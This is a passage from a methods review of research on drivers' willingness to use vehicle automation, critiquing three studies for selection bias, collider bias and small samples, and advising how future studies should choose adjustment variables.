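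To explain the shorter time in automation, Ansar and colleagues suggest that immigrants may be more careful in many parts of life, and so more cautious with automated technology. There is some evidence that newcomers drive carefully. Ontario hospitals admit recent immigrants for injuries suffered while driving at little more than half the rate of long-term residents, though newcomers may also drive less. But if drivers licensed elsewhere had been wary of the automation, they should have refused it more often. They refused it in 14% of their drives, compared with 28% for those with Ontario licences.

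This difference in refusals may explain why drivers licensed outside Ontario seemed to use the automation less, since the analysis of how long the car drove left out drives with a refusal. Suppose each group makes 100 drives, and in 70 of them a confident driver lets the car drive for 60% of the trip. In the other 30, hesitant drivers with Ontario licences refuse to hand over, while hesitant drivers licensed elsewhere wait and let the car drive for the last 20% of the trip.

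| Average share of trip automated | Ontario licence | Outside licence |
|---|---|---|
| Only drives with a hand-over | 60% | 48% |
| All drives | 42% | 48% |

In this invented example, the drivers with outside licences use the automation more overall, but an analysis that leaves out refusals makes them look 12 points less willing. The real gap could have arisen the same way. To find out, the researchers would need to include every trip and count refusals as zero.

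The regression's estimates for licence, age and familiarity may also be biased, in either direction, because it adjusts for how hard people accelerated while driving by hand. That may partly depend on how soon they handed over control, so the regression may be adjusting for a result of the choice it is meant to explain.

The groups are also small. The 44 drives with outside licences represent about 17 people. If one willing person who made three drives had been reluctant, the group's hand-over rate would have fallen from 86% to 80%. The coefficient of 1.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.6, so the odds of handing over could be anywhere from slightly higher to about 13 times as high. The researchers recorded where the licence came from but not immigration status, so the explanation that newcomers to Ontario were readier to try the automation is as good as the explanation that immigrants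 are more careful, and neither has much support.

### Licence and practice in a van without a steering wheel

Driving experience can matter even among people who have never used automation. In *Influence of conventional driving habits on takeover performance in joystick-controlled autonomous vehicles*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 89 young people in a self-driving van on a university campus in China. The van had no steering wheel and travelled at less than 10 km/h. Participants controlled it with a handset whose gear buttons were labelled Y, A, X and B, as on some game controllers.

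None of the participants had used an automated vehicle before. When a researcher told them to take over, they had to brake to a stop, put the van in gear, drive forward and return control to the automation. The table shows average times and participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of how unaccustomed they felt to the joystick.

| Group | People | Average age | Time to react | Total time | Felt unaccustomed |
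|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 28 | 19.9 | 1.53 s | 8.44 s | 3.57 |
| New licence, under 3,000 km of driving | 33 | 20.1 | 1.60 s | 12.22 s | 5.73 |
| Licensed over two years, over 10,000 km | 28 | 22.8 | 2.23 s | 11.09 s | 9.68 |

People without licences were the fastest. He and colleagues conclude that drivers had to overcome habits they had formed with a steering wheel. In a second task, participants had to stop the van before it reached a plastic barrier. The groups braked about equally hard, and their stopping distances did not differ significantly at the 5% level.

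Because the study included only young people who had never used automation, neither a wide range of ages nor prior experience of automation can explain the differences. But the researchers could not assign who had a licence, and people without one might have differed in other ways. For example, they might have spent more time playing video games, which would help them use this handset.

The three groups also show why researchers should record licence and practice separately. New drivers took 3.78 seconds longer than people without a licence, but experienced drivers were about a second faster than new ones. A study that recorded only whether people had a licence would have missed the difference between new and experienced drivers. Years with a licence are not a good substitute for practice either. In *Highly automated driving*, annual distance driven predicted whether drivers coped with a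 critical takeover, but age and years with a licence did not.

These experiments measured how people took back control, not whether they wanted to hand it over. An experienced driver who finds the takeover awkward might become less willing to use the automation, but He and colleagues did not test this. Their results may not apply to cars with a steering wheel, where old habits should help.

### Age and education among people who already use automation

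For *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence …*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 628 people who used a Level 2 car at least monthly. They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together and can represent mediation directly. In this model, drivers' traits and the car's performance affect trust and the feeling of safety, which affect how often people use the automation.

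| Driver's trait | Effect on trust | Effect on feeling safe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.041 | 0.012 |
| Being male | 0.072 | 0.235 (significant) |
| Education | −0.006 | 0.030 |
| Distance driven in the past year | 0.131 (significant) | −0.004 |

Researchers estimate an effect that passes through a mediator by multiplying the coefficients along its path. The coefficient was 0.131 from distance driven to trust and 0.466 from trust to use, so the effect of distance driven on use through trust is about 0.06, which is very small. Trust was much more strongly related to the car's performance, with coefficients of 0.383 for detecting lane markings and 0.325 for accelerating and braking smoothly. This supports the view that experience increases willingness when the car performs well.

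Nordhoff and colleagues take the result for distance as evidence that experience increases trust in automation. But they asked about all driving in the past year, not just driving with the automation on. People who trust the automation may also be more willing to take long trips, so trust could increase distance rather than the other way round.

Age and education appear to make little difference to trust among regular users in the model. They may still affect whether people start using automation, which the analysis could not test because it included only people who already used it. If older people are more often distrustful, and distrustful people of any age leave the automation off, the older people who remain in a survey of users will be the trusting ones and will look much like younger users. Regular use is a collider, since age and trust both affect it. The researchers recruited mainly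 through Tesla charging stations, car owners' groups and online forums, and acknowledge that their respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic.

The result for sex needs particular caution. According to the paper's text, 81% of respondents were men, but the table lists that percentage under the code for women. The text is more plausible, but if the same mix-up affected the model, women felt safer than men. The full model also failed one of the researchers' own tests of how well it fitted the data. They required a comparative fit index of at least 0.90, but the index was 0.828 once they added drivers' traits and the car's performance.

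### How to analyse the next study

Researchers should first measure familiarity, prior experience and driving experience separately. A yes-or-no question about familiarity combines too many things, as does a licence class such as G2. It would be better to ask what people know about the automation, how often they have used it, how far they drive each year, when they began driving and how long they have lived in the country. Researchers should also check what equipment each person's car has, because Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Do I have it?* that many drivers misjudge this.

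They should then choose what to adjust for by its likely causal role. For a study of how familiarity affects willingness, the choices might look like this:

| Factor | Likely role | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education | Confounders | Adjust for them |
| Licence class, distance driven and time in the country | Possible confounders that overlap | Record each one and adjust for those that could affect both familiarity and willingness |
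| Enthusiasm for technology before any contact with automation | Confounder | Adjust for it |
| Trust and comfort after learning about the car | Mediators | Leave them out when estimating the total effect |
| Acceleration during the drive | Possible result of the choice to hand over | Leave it out |
| Regular use of automation | Collider | Do not limit the sample to regular users |

Some of these choices are debatable. An interest in technology could influence a person's education, for instance. *Principles of confounder selection* acknowledges that researchers rarely know every causal link. They can at least draw a diagram of the links they assume, publish it before collecting data, and report whether the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

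If people drive more than once, the analysis has to treat each person's drives as related. The Toronto participants averaged about 2.5 drives each. If the correlation between two choices by the same person were 0.5, the 172 drives would contain about as much information as 98 drives by different people. Researchers can allow for this by including a term for each driver in the model, or by calculating standard errors that treat the driver rather than the drive as the independent unit.

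Finally, researchers should name in advance any combinations of traits they will test, such as whether familiarity matters more to new drivers than to experienced ones. Five of the seven factors in the Toronto study's binary model were combinations. Combinations also need much larger samples, because detecting a difference in an effect between two equal groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. An experiment that needed 600 drivers in each group to detect a seven-point effect of practice would need about 2,400 in each to detect a seven-point difference in that effect between men and women.
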